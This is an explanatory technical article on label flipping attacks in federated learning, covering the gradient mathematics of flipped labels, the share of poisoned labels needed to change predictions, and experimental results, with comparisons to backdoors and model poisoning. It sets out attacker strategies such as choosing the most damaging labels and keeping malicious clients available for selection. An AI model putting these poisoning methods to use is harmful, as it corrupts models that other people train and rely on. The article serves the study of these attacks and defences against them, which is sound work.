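# Label flipping attacks in federated learning, and feature collision as a way to disguise them

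## Federated learning and who can tamper with it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without requiring them to hand it over. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server averages the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos on a phone and the words its owner types make good training data, but much of it is private.

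In federated learning, clients keep their training data to themselves, so the server cannot inspect it. In a label flipping attack, a client might relabel its photographs of dogs as cats, train exactly as the software prescribes, and send in the result. If enough clients do this, the shared model learns to classify dogs as cats. Feature collision, which comes from a separate line of work, alters an image slightly so that the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of an image from another class. Whether feature collision can disguise label flipping depends on what the server receives in each round of training.

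### One round of federated averaging

1. The server draws a random sample of clients and sends each one the global model, that is, the current values of all the shared model's parameters. Call them θₜ, for round t.
2. Each sampled client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client subtracts θₜ from the parameters it has ended up with and sends back the difference, its update Δₖ.
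4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the global model.

In symbols, following Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

The sum runs over the sampled clients only, nₖ is the number of training examples on client k, and n is the total across the sample. Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 300 photographs, and their training changed one parameter by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The average is (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.1 − 300 × 0.1) / 500 = 0, so the parameter doesn't change, although two of the three clients increased it. The server accepts the counts nₖ without checking them, and Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a dishonest client can easily inflate its own.

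When McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the resulting network performed badly. When both networks had started from the same values and then trained on different data, the average did better on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because all of a round's clients start from the same θₜ.

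Clients' data can differ a great deal. If one large dataset were split among the clients at random, each client's share would resemble the whole, and the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed). Data on real phones are non-IID. For example, one owner photographs a dog every day and another never does. Federated averaging can cope with non-IID data, but malicious clients become harder for the server to detect, because an honest client with unusual data also sends an unusual update.

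In 2021, federated learning was used in Google's Gboard keyboard for next-word prediction, in Apple's Siri for speech recognition and by the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). Plain averaging was the only aggregation rule such applications used in practice, according to the same paper. A deployment involves either thousands to billions of phones, with a small fraction sampled each round, or up to about a hundred institutions, such as banks or hospitals, which all train in every round.

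### From a photograph to a gradient

An image classifier whose classes include dog and cat can be split into two parts, the feature extractor and the last layer. The feature extractor is everything before the last layer. It turns the pixels of an image x into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called the feature vector and written φ(x). Each feature vector is a point in the latent space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. A well-trained extractor puts dogs near other dogs and cats near other cats, though an occasional small, fluffy dog lands close to the cats.

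The last layer is the output layer. It holds one list of weights per class, and it scores a class by multiplying the feature vector with that class's weights, entry by entry, and adding up the products plus a constant:

z_dog = w_dog · φ(x) + b_dog

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. With two classes, a score of 2 for dog and 0 for cat gives a probability of 0.88 for dog and 0.12 for cat.

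Training also needs a measure of how wrong the model is, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled class. For the same model and photograph, the loss is 0.13 if the label is "dog", but 2.13 if somebody has changed it to "cat".

The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. An update Δₖ is the sum of many such steps, so a false label affects the update the server receives only through the gradients it produces.

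### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Most work on these attacks assumes an honest server and some malicious clients. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways an attacker can obtain malicious clients: adding its own devices, breaking into other people's, or bribing the owners. Attackers can also be outsiders, such as an eavesdropper on the connection or a user of the finished model, but *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes insiders as generally more dangerous.

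Attackers differ in how much of a client they control. Some can change only the labels. Others can change all the local data, including the images, but the client's software still trains as designed. The most powerful attackers bypass training and write the update themselves. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the advantage of writing the update directly with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who can only change the training data is limited to those two values, while one who writes the update can submit any number.

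That power is hard to get, since the attacker has to break into each device and stay there. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who tampers with data could realistically control at most about 0.1% of clients, and one who writes updates at most 0.01%. Earlier papers on attacks against general accuracy had assumed 20 to 50%. Gboard has roughly one billion installations, so controlling even 25% of them would mean breaking into 250 million phones.

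These ceilings come from surveys and from discussions with practitioners. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them a good view of production systems but may also have inclined them to judge those systems favorably. The ceilings are for federations of phones, whereas in a federation of 20 hospitals, one bad participant is already 5%. For that setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make hand-written updates unlikely. This is reasonable, but it applies more to tampered software than to tampered labels. In their experiments, poisoned data did no harm in that setting either, though they tested only attacks on general accuracy, not on a single class.

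Tolpegin and colleagues note that a non-expert can carry out label flipping, and that the attack works without knowing the network's design, the loss function or the overall distribution of the data. Every sampled client receives the global model, but on a phone the model sits inside an app, so an attacker who wants to read its parameters has to break into the device. The model in training is also different from the one the app uses for predictions, so an attacker can't learn about it by experimenting with the keyboard. This limited access matters for feature collision, because the attacker needs the feature extractor, or a good substitute for it, to compute feature vectors.

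A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on particular inputs or classes, such as dogs, without affecting the rest, while an untargeted attack is meant to lower overall accuracy. Tolpegin and colleagues consider targeted attacks harder to notice because the other classes keep working. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks are harder to notice, because a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy can't know that 85% was possible, so a small overall loss can go unnoticed for a long time. Both points seem right, and which one matters more depends on whether the provider tests each class separately on data it trusts.

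### Label flipping, backdoors and model poisoning

Data poisoning means changing the training data, and model poisoning means changing the model or the update directly. Both terms describe the attacker's method, while "backdoor" describes an outcome. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

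| Attack | What the attacker changes | When the finished model errs |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping (data poisoning) | Labels of training examples; the inputs stay as they are | On ordinary photographs of dogs |
| Backdoor | Typically training inputs, by adding a trigger, along with their labels | On inputs that carry the trigger |
| Model poisoning | The update itself | Wherever the attacker aimed, from one class to all of them |

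Researchers define "backdoor" and "model poisoning" in different ways. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both training and test data. Shejwalkar and colleagues also include "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger occurs naturally, such as stripes in the background of a car photo, so the attacker need not alter the test image. Xie and colleagues classify backdoors as attacks that tamper with both data and updates. Fung and colleagues use "model poisoning" for all these attacks, including label flipping.

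Anyone who poisons a centrally collected dataset risks someone looking through the data and noticing a dog labeled "cat". This risk led to clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the inputs but every label still looks right to a person. In federated learning the server cannot see a client's training data, so, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) observes, the attacker does not need to keep the labels clean.

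### From spam filters to federated clients

NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) is a preliminary study of attacks that change only the labels. It tested them on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin.

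In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) asked which labels an attacker should flip when it can flip only a limited number. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 7 × 10³⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 300. Their method looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly but a classifier trained on the altered data fits well. On one artificial dataset of 100 training examples, 20 flips chosen by this method raised the error of one type of support vector machine from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. The choice of labels can therefore matter far more than the number flipped. However, the attacker in this study sees the entire training set, which a federated client never does.

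Shen, Tople and Saxena extended the study of label flipping to joint training in *AUROR* (2016). In the system they studied, users kept their data and uploaded gradients, much as in federated learning. Malicious users mislabelled handwritten digits, for example 1s as 3s. When 10% of the users were malicious, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time.

Fung and colleagues then attacked federated learning itself. Ten honest clients each held a single digit, an extreme case of non-IID data, and the malicious clients held 1s labeled as 7s. With one malicious client, the final model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two, 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The survey *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019) reported these figures before the better-known work of 2020. An attacker's share of the clients that hold the targeted class can matter much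 more than its share of all clients. Here the two attackers were a sixth of all clients, but they outnumbered honest clients two to one on the digit 1, because only one honest client held any 1s.

In 2020 Tolpegin and colleagues extended the attack to deep networks and to IID data spread over fifty clients. The attacker picks a source class it wants the model to misclassify and a target class it wants the model to predict instead. Every malicious client then relabels all its source-class examples as the target class, which requires no optimisation. One of the pairs they tried was dog to cat.

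This is a one-way flip. The malicious client relabels its dogs as cats and leaves its cats alone, so it has no examples left with the label "dog". In a two-way swap, it also relabels its cats as dogs, so both labels remain but their meanings are exchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a rule from earlier work that swaps labels throughout a dataset. With an even number C of classes, numbered from 0 to C − 1, the rule changes label y to C − 1 − y. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, dogs (class 5) trade labels with deer (class 4), and cats (class 3) with frogs (class 6). The rule corrupts every class, which suits an attacker who wants general inaccuracy, while the one-way flip suits one who wants the model to misclassify dogs but little else. Papers use "label flipping" for both, so a damage figure for one is a poor guide to the other.

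## How a wrong label becomes a wrong gradient

A flipped label affects a client's update only through the gradient, and the effect is easiest to calculate at the output layer.

### The gradient of one example

For an example with label y, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y. Writing out the softmax gives

loss = −z_y + ln(Σⱼ e^zⱼ)

Suppose the score of one class, z_c, rises slightly. The second term then rises at the rate e^z_c / Σⱼ e^zⱼ, which is p_c. The first term falls at a rate of 1 if c is the label, and otherwise doesn't change. The score itself is z_c = w_c · φ(x) + b_c, so raising one entry of w_c raises z_c in proportion to the matching entry of φ(x). Together these give the gradient on the weights of class c:

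- (p_c − 1) · φ(x), if c is the given label
- p_c · φ(x), if it is any other class

The coefficient, the number in front of φ(x), is also the gradient on the constant b_c. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the coefficient is negative for the labelled class and positive for the others. The coefficients add up to zero across classes. Training subtracts the gradient, so it raises the labelled class's score for this image and lowers the other scores. As the predicted probability of the label approaches 1, the coefficients shrink towards zero, and so does the example's effect on training.

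*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) derived the same formula to show a privacy leak. The labelled class is the only one with a negative coefficient, so anyone who sees the gradient of a single example can read off its label. The method recovered the label every time on three image datasets. It is of limited help against label flipping because it recovers the label the client trained on. For a dog relabelled as a cat, it returns "cat", as it would for a real cat. It also needs a separate gradient for each example, whereas a client's update mixes many examples.

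### What the flip changes

Relabeling a dog as a cat changes the dog coefficient from p_dog − 1 to p_dog and the cat coefficient from p_cat to p_cat − 1, so both change sign. The coefficients of all the other classes stay the same, because those classes are wrong under either label. Whatever the model currently predicts, the flip adds φ(x) to the gradient on the dog weights and subtracts φ(x) from the gradient on the cat weights.

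An example model has two classes, dog and cat, and two features, with both constants fixed at zero. The weights are (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for cat. A photograph of a dog has the feature vector φ = (2, 1), so its scores are 2 for dog and 1 for cat, which give p_dog = 0.731 and p_cat = 0.269.

| Gradient on | Label "dog" | Label "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog weights | −0.269 · (2, 1) | +0.731 · (2, 1) |
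| Cat weights | +0.269 · (2, 1) | −0.731 · (2, 1) |

The flipped gradient points the opposite way and is 2.7 times as large. With a step size of 0.1, one honest step raises p_dog from 0.731 to 0.781, and one flipped step lowers it to 0.567.

The flipped gradient is larger because the model already assigns most of the probability to the correct class, so the true label produces only a small gradient. For the dog weights, the flipped gradient is p_dog / (1 − p_dog) times as large as the true one. This ratio is 1 when p_dog is 0.5 and 99 when p_dog is 0.99, so a flipped label has the most effect on a model that is already accurate.

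No coefficient can exceed 1 in size, so one flipped example contributes at most its own feature vector to the gradient for any class's weights. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to derive a bound for softmax regression, which is an output layer with no trained feature extractor beneath it. If the features are non-negative, the distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient is at most 2√K times the length of the longest client-average feature vector, where K is the number of classes. The bound holds however many labels the client flips. In the paper's experiments with small neural networks, the distance also stayed bounded.

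The flip also affects the feature extractor. The gradient on φ(x) is the sum of each class's weights multiplied by its coefficient. In the example, the honest label pushes the photograph's features in the direction (1, −1), further towards the dogs, and the flipped label pushes them 2.7 times as hard in the direction (−1, 1), towards the cats. The extractor can't move one photograph's features independently, because all images share its parameters. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) notes that the error in any earlier layer mixes the errors of all the later ones, and that the first layers mostly extract features common to many classes. A flip is therefore easiest to see in the output-layer weights of the two classes involved. Label flipping changes the coefficient but not φ(x), which is what feature collision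 manipulates.

### One flipped client among ten

Suppose ten clients each hold this photograph, or ones with the same features, and one of them has relabelled it. Each takes a single training step. The average coefficient on the dog weights is

(9 × (−0.269) + 0.731) / 10 = −0.169

The sign is still negative, so the global model still becomes more confident that the photograph shows a dog, but the one malicious client has slowed the learning by 37%.

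The attack slows training and also limits the model's confidence, with the limit set by the share of flipped labels. Nine of the ten labels subtract 1 from p_dog, so the average coefficient is p_dog − 0.9. It reaches zero when p_dog = 0.9, because the nine honest clients' contributions of −0.1 each cancel the malicious client's +0.9. If the model starts out more confident than that, training lowers its confidence. At p_dog = 0.99, for example, the average coefficient is +0.09.

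### How many flips change the answer

Let f be the share of dog examples labelled "cat", among examples the model can't otherwise tell apart. The average coefficient is p_dog − (1 − f) for dog and p_cat − f for cat. Both are zero, and the cross-entropy is lowest, when

p_dog = 1 − f and p_cat = f

With 30% of the labels flipped, the model converges to a 70% probability for "dog" and still predicts "dog". With 60% flipped, it predicts "cat". For clear photographs, the prediction changes only once f exceeds one half. Below that, flipping labels lowers the model's confidence but causes no extra mistakes.

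The fraction f is a share of dog examples, so it equals the share of malicious clients only if all clients hold similar numbers of dog examples. In the experiment by Fung and colleagues, one malicious client brought f to about one half and two brought it to about two thirds, assuming all clients held similar amounts of data. The attack partially succeeded with one malicious client and nearly completely succeeded with two, which is roughly where the rule puts the change.

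Not every photograph is clear. Some blurry images could be either animal, and a perfectly trained model would give them, say, 60% dog and 40% cat. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, give the general relation. Let T be a table whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. If p is the list of correct class probabilities for an image, the cross-entropy on the corrupted labels is lowest at

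p̃ = Tᵀp

For the one-way flip, this means dog keeps a fraction 1 − f of its probability and the rest goes to cat. If a fifth of the dog labels are flipped (f = 0.2), the blurry image goes from 60% dog to 48%, and the model classifies it as a cat. When dog and cat are the only candidates and the correct probability of dog is q, the prediction changes to cat once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2q). This threshold is 44% for an image with q = 0.9 and 17% for one with q = 0.6. Source-class recall should therefore start to fall well before f reaches one half, beginning with the dogs that look most like cats.

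In a two-way swap, by contrast, a share f of dogs are labeled as cats and the same share of cats as dogs. At f = 0.2, the blurry image goes from 60% to 56% dog, so the answer is still dog. The swap multiplies the gap between the two probabilities by 1 − 2f, so the gap changes sign only at f = 0.5, whether the image is blurry or clear. Zhang and Sugiyama's team illustrate the same contrast with three classes. Noise spread evenly over all classes leaves the decision boundaries where they were, while flips from one class to another move them.

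These results rest on several assumptions:

- The chance of a flip depends only on the true class. *Label Noise* (2024) states the relation for flip rates that vary from image to image, and then the share that matters is the local one. If the malicious clients hold only huskies, f may be high for huskies and zero for poodles.
- The model is flexible enough to output any probabilities, the data are plentiful, and training reaches the minimum.
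- Federated averaging ends up where training on everyone's pooled data would.

Large networks often violate the second assumption. At f = 0.3, the model should give no image more than a 70% probability of being a dog, but Zhang and colleagues report that networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident and exceed such limits. One likely reason is that a large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them with similar examples. So p_cat = f indicates which way the model leans but predicts its output probability poorly.

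*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) reports a partial test of this. Ten clients trained only the output layer of a pretrained network that recognises sketches, and malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. Relabelling 2% or 21% of all circles had no effect after 50 rounds. Half of the clients in the 21% run were malicious, but they happened to hold few circles. Relabelling 64% made the model misclassify 12.6% of circles, and relabelling all of them made it misclassify 97.8%. Perifanis and Pavlidis give much the same explanation as above, that averaging roughly minimises the pooled loss, and that "donut" is the better prediction for the pooled circles only when most of them carry that label.

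The 64% run fits the rule less well, since nearly every clear circle should have changed class. The error was still rising slowly when the run ended, so training had probably not reached the minimum. The clients' sketches were also hard for the starting model to classify, while the test sketches were ordinary ones, most of which it had been trained on, so the relabelled circles and the test circles were not really indistinguishable. There were no runs between 21% and 64%, so the experiment is consistent with a threshold at one half but can't locate it.

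### Several local steps and many rounds

So far each client has taken one step per round. Real clients take many, and recalculate the gradient after each. Suppose the ten clients take five steps of size 0.1 on the photograph before reporting. The malicious client's coefficient on the dog weights falls from 0.73 to 0.57, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.26, because its copy of the model assigns the false label a higher probability after each step. The honest coefficients shrink more slowly, from 0.27 to 0.14 in size. After five steps, the malicious update is 2.4 times as large as an honest one, compared with 2.7 times after a single step.

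The extra steps also move the resting point. If all ten clients take part in every round, the model now settles at p_dog ≈ 0.92 instead of 0.90, which slightly favours the majority. If nine of the ten clients were malicious, the same shift would favour them. With an even split, the resting point does not move, so the threshold in this example stays at one half.

That small shift is an instance of a general result. In *FedSplit*, Pathak and Wainwright (2020) studied clients with convex losses who use all their data at each step. If the clients take one step per round and training converges, it converges to the minimum of the joint loss. With more steps, it generally converges somewhere else, unless all the clients' losses have the same minimum. Flipped labels rule out that exception, because the malicious clients' best model differs from the honest clients' best model. According to *What Makes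 Local Updates Effective* (2025), training settles where the clients' full multi-step updates cancel out. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) adds that this point depends on the number and size of the steps. These results don't show that the shift is always small or that it always favours the majority. For deep networks, whose losses aren't convex, the pooled-loss picture is an approximation.

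Sampling matters more on phones. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 per round, about 95% of rounds contain no malicious client. Those rounds repair some of the damage, but slowly. At p_dog = 0.99, an honest round has a coefficient of −0.01, while a round with one malicious client in ten has +0.09, so it takes about nine honest rounds to undo one poisoned round. This agrees with the rule for f, because one poisoned round in ten, with one malicious client in ten, makes 1% of labels flipped overall, and the updates then cancel at p_dog = 0.99.

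Shejwalkar and colleagues warn that the effect of labels flipped once, before training starts, may quickly fade. That seems right for a client the server samples early and never again. But a client that keeps its flipped labels pushes the model back toward them each time the server samples it, and its gradient is larger the more the model has recovered.

Over many rounds, the coefficients for the flipped classes also diverge from those for the other classes. In classes that nobody flips, all clients train toward the same labels, and their coefficients shrink as the model learns. The coefficients for dogs and cats can't all shrink, because honest and malicious clients label the same images differently. Jebreel and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference.

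### Ways of choosing the new label

The table compares the one-way flip ("one pair") with four other rules. *GShield* (2025) is a defence meant to stop the one-way flip. In the table, y is the true label, ỹ is the new one, and C is the number of classes, numbered from 0. The last column applies the reasoning above to clear photographs of dogs, and gives the share that must be relabelled before the model stops predicting "dog".

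| Variant | New label | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | ỹ = cat if y = dog, otherwise ỹ = y | 1/2 |
| Mirror | ỹ = C − 1 − y (C even) | 1/2 |
| Cyclic shift | ỹ = (y + 1) mod C | 1/2 |
| Random | ỹ drawn evenly from the other C − 1 classes | (C − 1)/C |
| Least probable | ỹ = the class c with the lowest p_c(x) | 1/2 or more, depending on how the new labels spread |

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) use the cyclic shift in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. In CIFAR-10, it relabels cats as deer, deer as dogs and dogs as frogs. Each class gets only one wrong label, so the threshold is the same as for one pair, but the attack targets every class at once.

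Random flips, one of the strategies in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), are much weaker per label. The wrong labels are spread across all the other classes, so no single class overtakes "dog" until the flipped share passes (C − 1)/C, or 90% with ten classes. Random flips still lower the model's confidence.

Choosing the least probable class maximises the loss, which is −ln p_c for an assigned label c, but it increases the gradient by less. Suppose a model gives a photograph 90% dog, 9% cat and 1% truck. Relabelling it "truck" instead of "cat" nearly doubles the loss, from 2.4 to 4.6, but the gradient coefficient on the assigned class only changes from −0.91 to −0.99. The coefficient on the dog weights is +0.90 in both cases.

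This rule also requires a model to calculate the probabilities. Peng and colleagues let the poisoned client use the current global model. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see that model and has to train a substitute on the malicious clients' own data. They found the attack weaker when the substitute had a different architecture. In their experiments, whether the mirror rule or the least-probable rule did more harm depended on the dataset.

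An attacker with a limited number of flips can also choose which examples to relabel. This is tractable because, in the output-layer formula, each assigned label contributes a separate −φ(x) to the gradient for one class's weights, so each possible flip's effect on the average gradient can be calculated independently of the others. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, rank the possible flips in each round by how far they turn the average gradient away from the honest direction, then make the highest-ranked ones. They prove that this is the best choice for a single round of softmax regression with plain averaging, though it need not be the best over a whole training run. Their attack did more damage than the same number of random flips. However, their attacker can read the model's parameters and the honest gradients in every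 round, while a client who only relabels photographs on a phone sees neither.

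## How much damage flipped labels do

According to the rule for f, a few wrong labels should make the model misclassify only the dogs that look most like cats, and it should misclassify the clear dogs once f passes one half. Tolpegin and colleagues measured the damage in deep networks. On average their results roughly follow the rule, but the damage rises and falls sharply from one round to the next, depending on which clients the server draws.

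### Relabelling dogs as cats

Tolpegin and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, giving each about 1,000 images, roughly 100 of them dogs. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five clients, each trained for one pass through its own images, and the server took the plain average of the resulting models. Malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats. No client held any of the 10,000 test images, which included 1,000 per class. Each figure below is the average of ten runs, with the malicious clients picked at random. The last column shows results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, where malicious clients relabelled shirts as T-shirts.

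| Malicious clients | Dog recall lost (points) | Shirt recall lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −1.0 (a gain) |
| 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 43.4 |

The model recognised about 69% of the dogs without an attack and none of them when 40% of clients were malicious. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the loss of dog recall alone would have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of recall in total. Cats probably account for most of that gain, because a model that never predicts "dog" can't mistake a cat for one.

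With 10% malicious clients, the changes in recall follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Dog recall fell by 6.1 points, cat recall rose by 3.0, and the recall of the other eight classes rose by 0.2 points in total. Together, these changes lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, which a provider could easily attribute to chance. With more classes, the effect on overall accuracy is even smaller. If dogs were one of 100 equally common classes, misclassifying every dog would lower overall accuracy by at most one point.

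The losses at 20% and 30% fit the rule, which predicts that recall falls well before f reaches one half. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and even without an attack the model classified 200 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats, so many dogs were close to the boundary. At 40% the model recognized no dogs, although the rule predicts that it would still recognize the clear ones until 50%. This is partly because malicious clients often make up a much larger share of a single round than of the whole federation.

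### Swings from round to round

Suppose 5 of the 50 clients are malicious and the server draws five at random. The chance that all five are honest is

(45 · 44 · 43 · 42 · 41) / (50 · 49 · 48 · 47 · 46) ≈ 0.58

so about 42% of rounds contain at least one malicious client. Because all clients hold similar numbers of dogs, a single malicious client among the five flips a fifth of that round's dog labels. Two flip two fifths, and three push f past one half, where even clear dogs should change class. The same calculation for larger shares gives:

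| Malicious clients | Rounds with none | Rounds with one or two | Rounds with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 58% | 42% | 0.5% |
| 10 of 50 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 15 of 50 | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 20 of 50 | 7% | 62% | 31% |

When 10% of clients are malicious, they make up a majority of those selected in about one round in 200, or about once per training run. At 40%, they do so in almost a third of rounds.

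Source-class recall closely tracks the number of malicious clients selected in each round. Tolpegin and colleagues compared consecutive rounds and found that recall could drop by 40 to 60 percentage points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and could rise by as much when it had three or four fewer.

The result therefore depends heavily on the last round. The finished model recognised 57.5% of dogs when the last round included at least one malicious client, and 73.1% when it included none. The gap averaged 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 points on Fashion-MNIST, over three pairs of classes. It was largest for coats relabelled as shirts, where the model recognised 51.5% of coats with a malicious client in the last round and 89.6% without one.

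The average loss at 10% therefore combines runs that end on a poisoned round with runs that don't, and their losses are quite different. A 42% chance of losing 15.6 points gives an average loss of 6.6 points, close to the measured losses. Chance may also explain why the paper gives the loss at 10% as 7.9 points in one place and 6.1 in another. About four of ten runs should end on a poisoned round, but three or six would not be unusual, and each additional one raises the average loss by 1.6 points.

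Timing matters for the same reason. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall fell during those rounds, recovered soon afterwards, and usually ended at the same level as without an attack. In a few CIFAR-10 runs, recovery took an extra 50 to 100 rounds. When malicious clients took part only after round 75, recall fluctuated until the end of training, and in one CIFAR-10 run it finished about 10 points below the level without an attack.

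However, recovery isn't always quick. At 40% malicious clients, the average final dog recall was zero, so no run ended with a model that could recognize dogs. Yet about a third of the runs should have had at most one malicious client in the last round. One mostly honest round was apparently not enough to restore dog recall after so many poisoned rounds.

An attacker can also get its clients selected more often. Gboard trains only on phones that are plugged in and on Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day, while an attacker can leave its phones on a charger. Tolpegin and colleagues modelled this by raising the chance that each selected client is malicious to between 60% and 90%, starting at round 75. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, the loss of recall could exceed 20 points, and it grew as the malicious clients became more available. At 90%, malicious clients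 outnumber honest ones in almost every round, even if they are only a tenth of all clients. With fewer malicious clients, higher availability made little difference, because there weren't enough of them to fill a round.

### Flipped labels against hand-written updates

An attacker who can only flip labels has far fewer options than one who writes the update directly. With n examples and two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels, and each gives one gradient. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied how much harm such an attacker can still do.

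The experiments used logistic regression, a classifier without a trained feature extractor, on the raw pixels of images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker can access a share k of the training labels and may flip up to a share b of those, so it changes at most k · b of all labels. After each pass through the data, the labels return to their correct values and the attacker chooses again which ones to flip.

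With two classes, flipping 0.1% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 6%, and flipping up to 25% was enough to keep the model no better than random guessing. With ten classes, flipping 5% lowered accuracy by 10 to 19%. For the same total number of flips, an attacker with access to more labels did more harm because it had more examples to choose from.

The rule for f makes the 25% result less surprising. If an attacker made all those flips in one of two equally large classes, it would mislabel half of that class, the point at which the rule says the model's answers for that class change. Just past that point, the model gives the same answer for every image and is right half the time.

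The 0.1% result is much harder to reconcile with the rule, which predicts almost no effect from so few flips, only about ten images in these datasets. The likely explanation is that the attacker picks the most damaging labels again on every pass, so the model never settles. Each flip may also have had an unusually large effect, because a flip adds the example's whole feature vector to the gradient, and here that vector was the image itself, with unnormalised pixel values.

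These experiments measure the harm from label flipping but don't compare it with hand-written updates under the same budget. Shejwalkar and colleagues made a more direct comparison in simulated federations of thousands of clients, and found that hand-written updates did more damage than tampered data with a tenth as many clients. On CIFAR-10, tampered data on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, while hand-written updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, tampered data lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and hand-written updates lowered it by 9.0.

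Their paper reports inconsistent results for its third dataset, FEMNIST, which consists of handwritten letters and digits. The introduction gives losses of 2 points for tampered data and 10 for updates the attacker writes directly, but the results section gives about 5 and 2, respectively. The other two datasets still suggest that label flipping is clearly weaker than writing updates directly when the attacker can't see the model or the honest gradients. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi narrowed the difference by letting their attacker see both, but anyone with that much access to a phone could probably write the update too.

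### Flipped labels against backdoors

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Averaged over the defences, their label flipping attack, which targeted one class, made the model give the attacker's answer for 26.6% of the attacked images on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10. BadNets, a simple backdoor triggered by a small pattern, succeeded 73.3% of the time on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10.

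The rule for f explains this difference. When a malicious client relabels a dog, honest clients supply similar dogs with the correct label, so the model trains on conflicting labels. But honest clients have no images with the backdoor's pattern, so the attacker supplies every label for images that carry it, and f is effectively 100% however few malicious clients there are. The model can learn the pattern without losing anything it has learned about ordinary dogs.

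Even 9.1% may overstate the effect of the flips on CIFAR-10. The measure counts every attacked image that the model assigns to the target class, including those it would have misclassified anyway. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, an untampered model misclassified 20% of dogs as cats. The normal rate is much lower for classes that look less alike, so an attack's success rate means little without the untampered model's rate for the same classes.

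The benchmark also compared one local training step per round with several. Most of its data-poisoning attacks became stronger with several steps, but label flipping didn't. On MNIST with non-IID data, label flipping's success rate fell from 39.2% with one step to 20.6% with several. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 7.4% to 4.7% with non-IID data and hardly changed with IID data. This is consistent with the small example in which extra local steps slightly favoured the honest majority, although the averages also reflect how well each defence worked in each setting.

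### Results from intrusion detection

Several recent studies look at intrusion detection, where organisations jointly train a model to recognise attacks in their network traffic. An attacker would naturally flip labels to mark attack traffic as harmless, so that the trained model lets it through.

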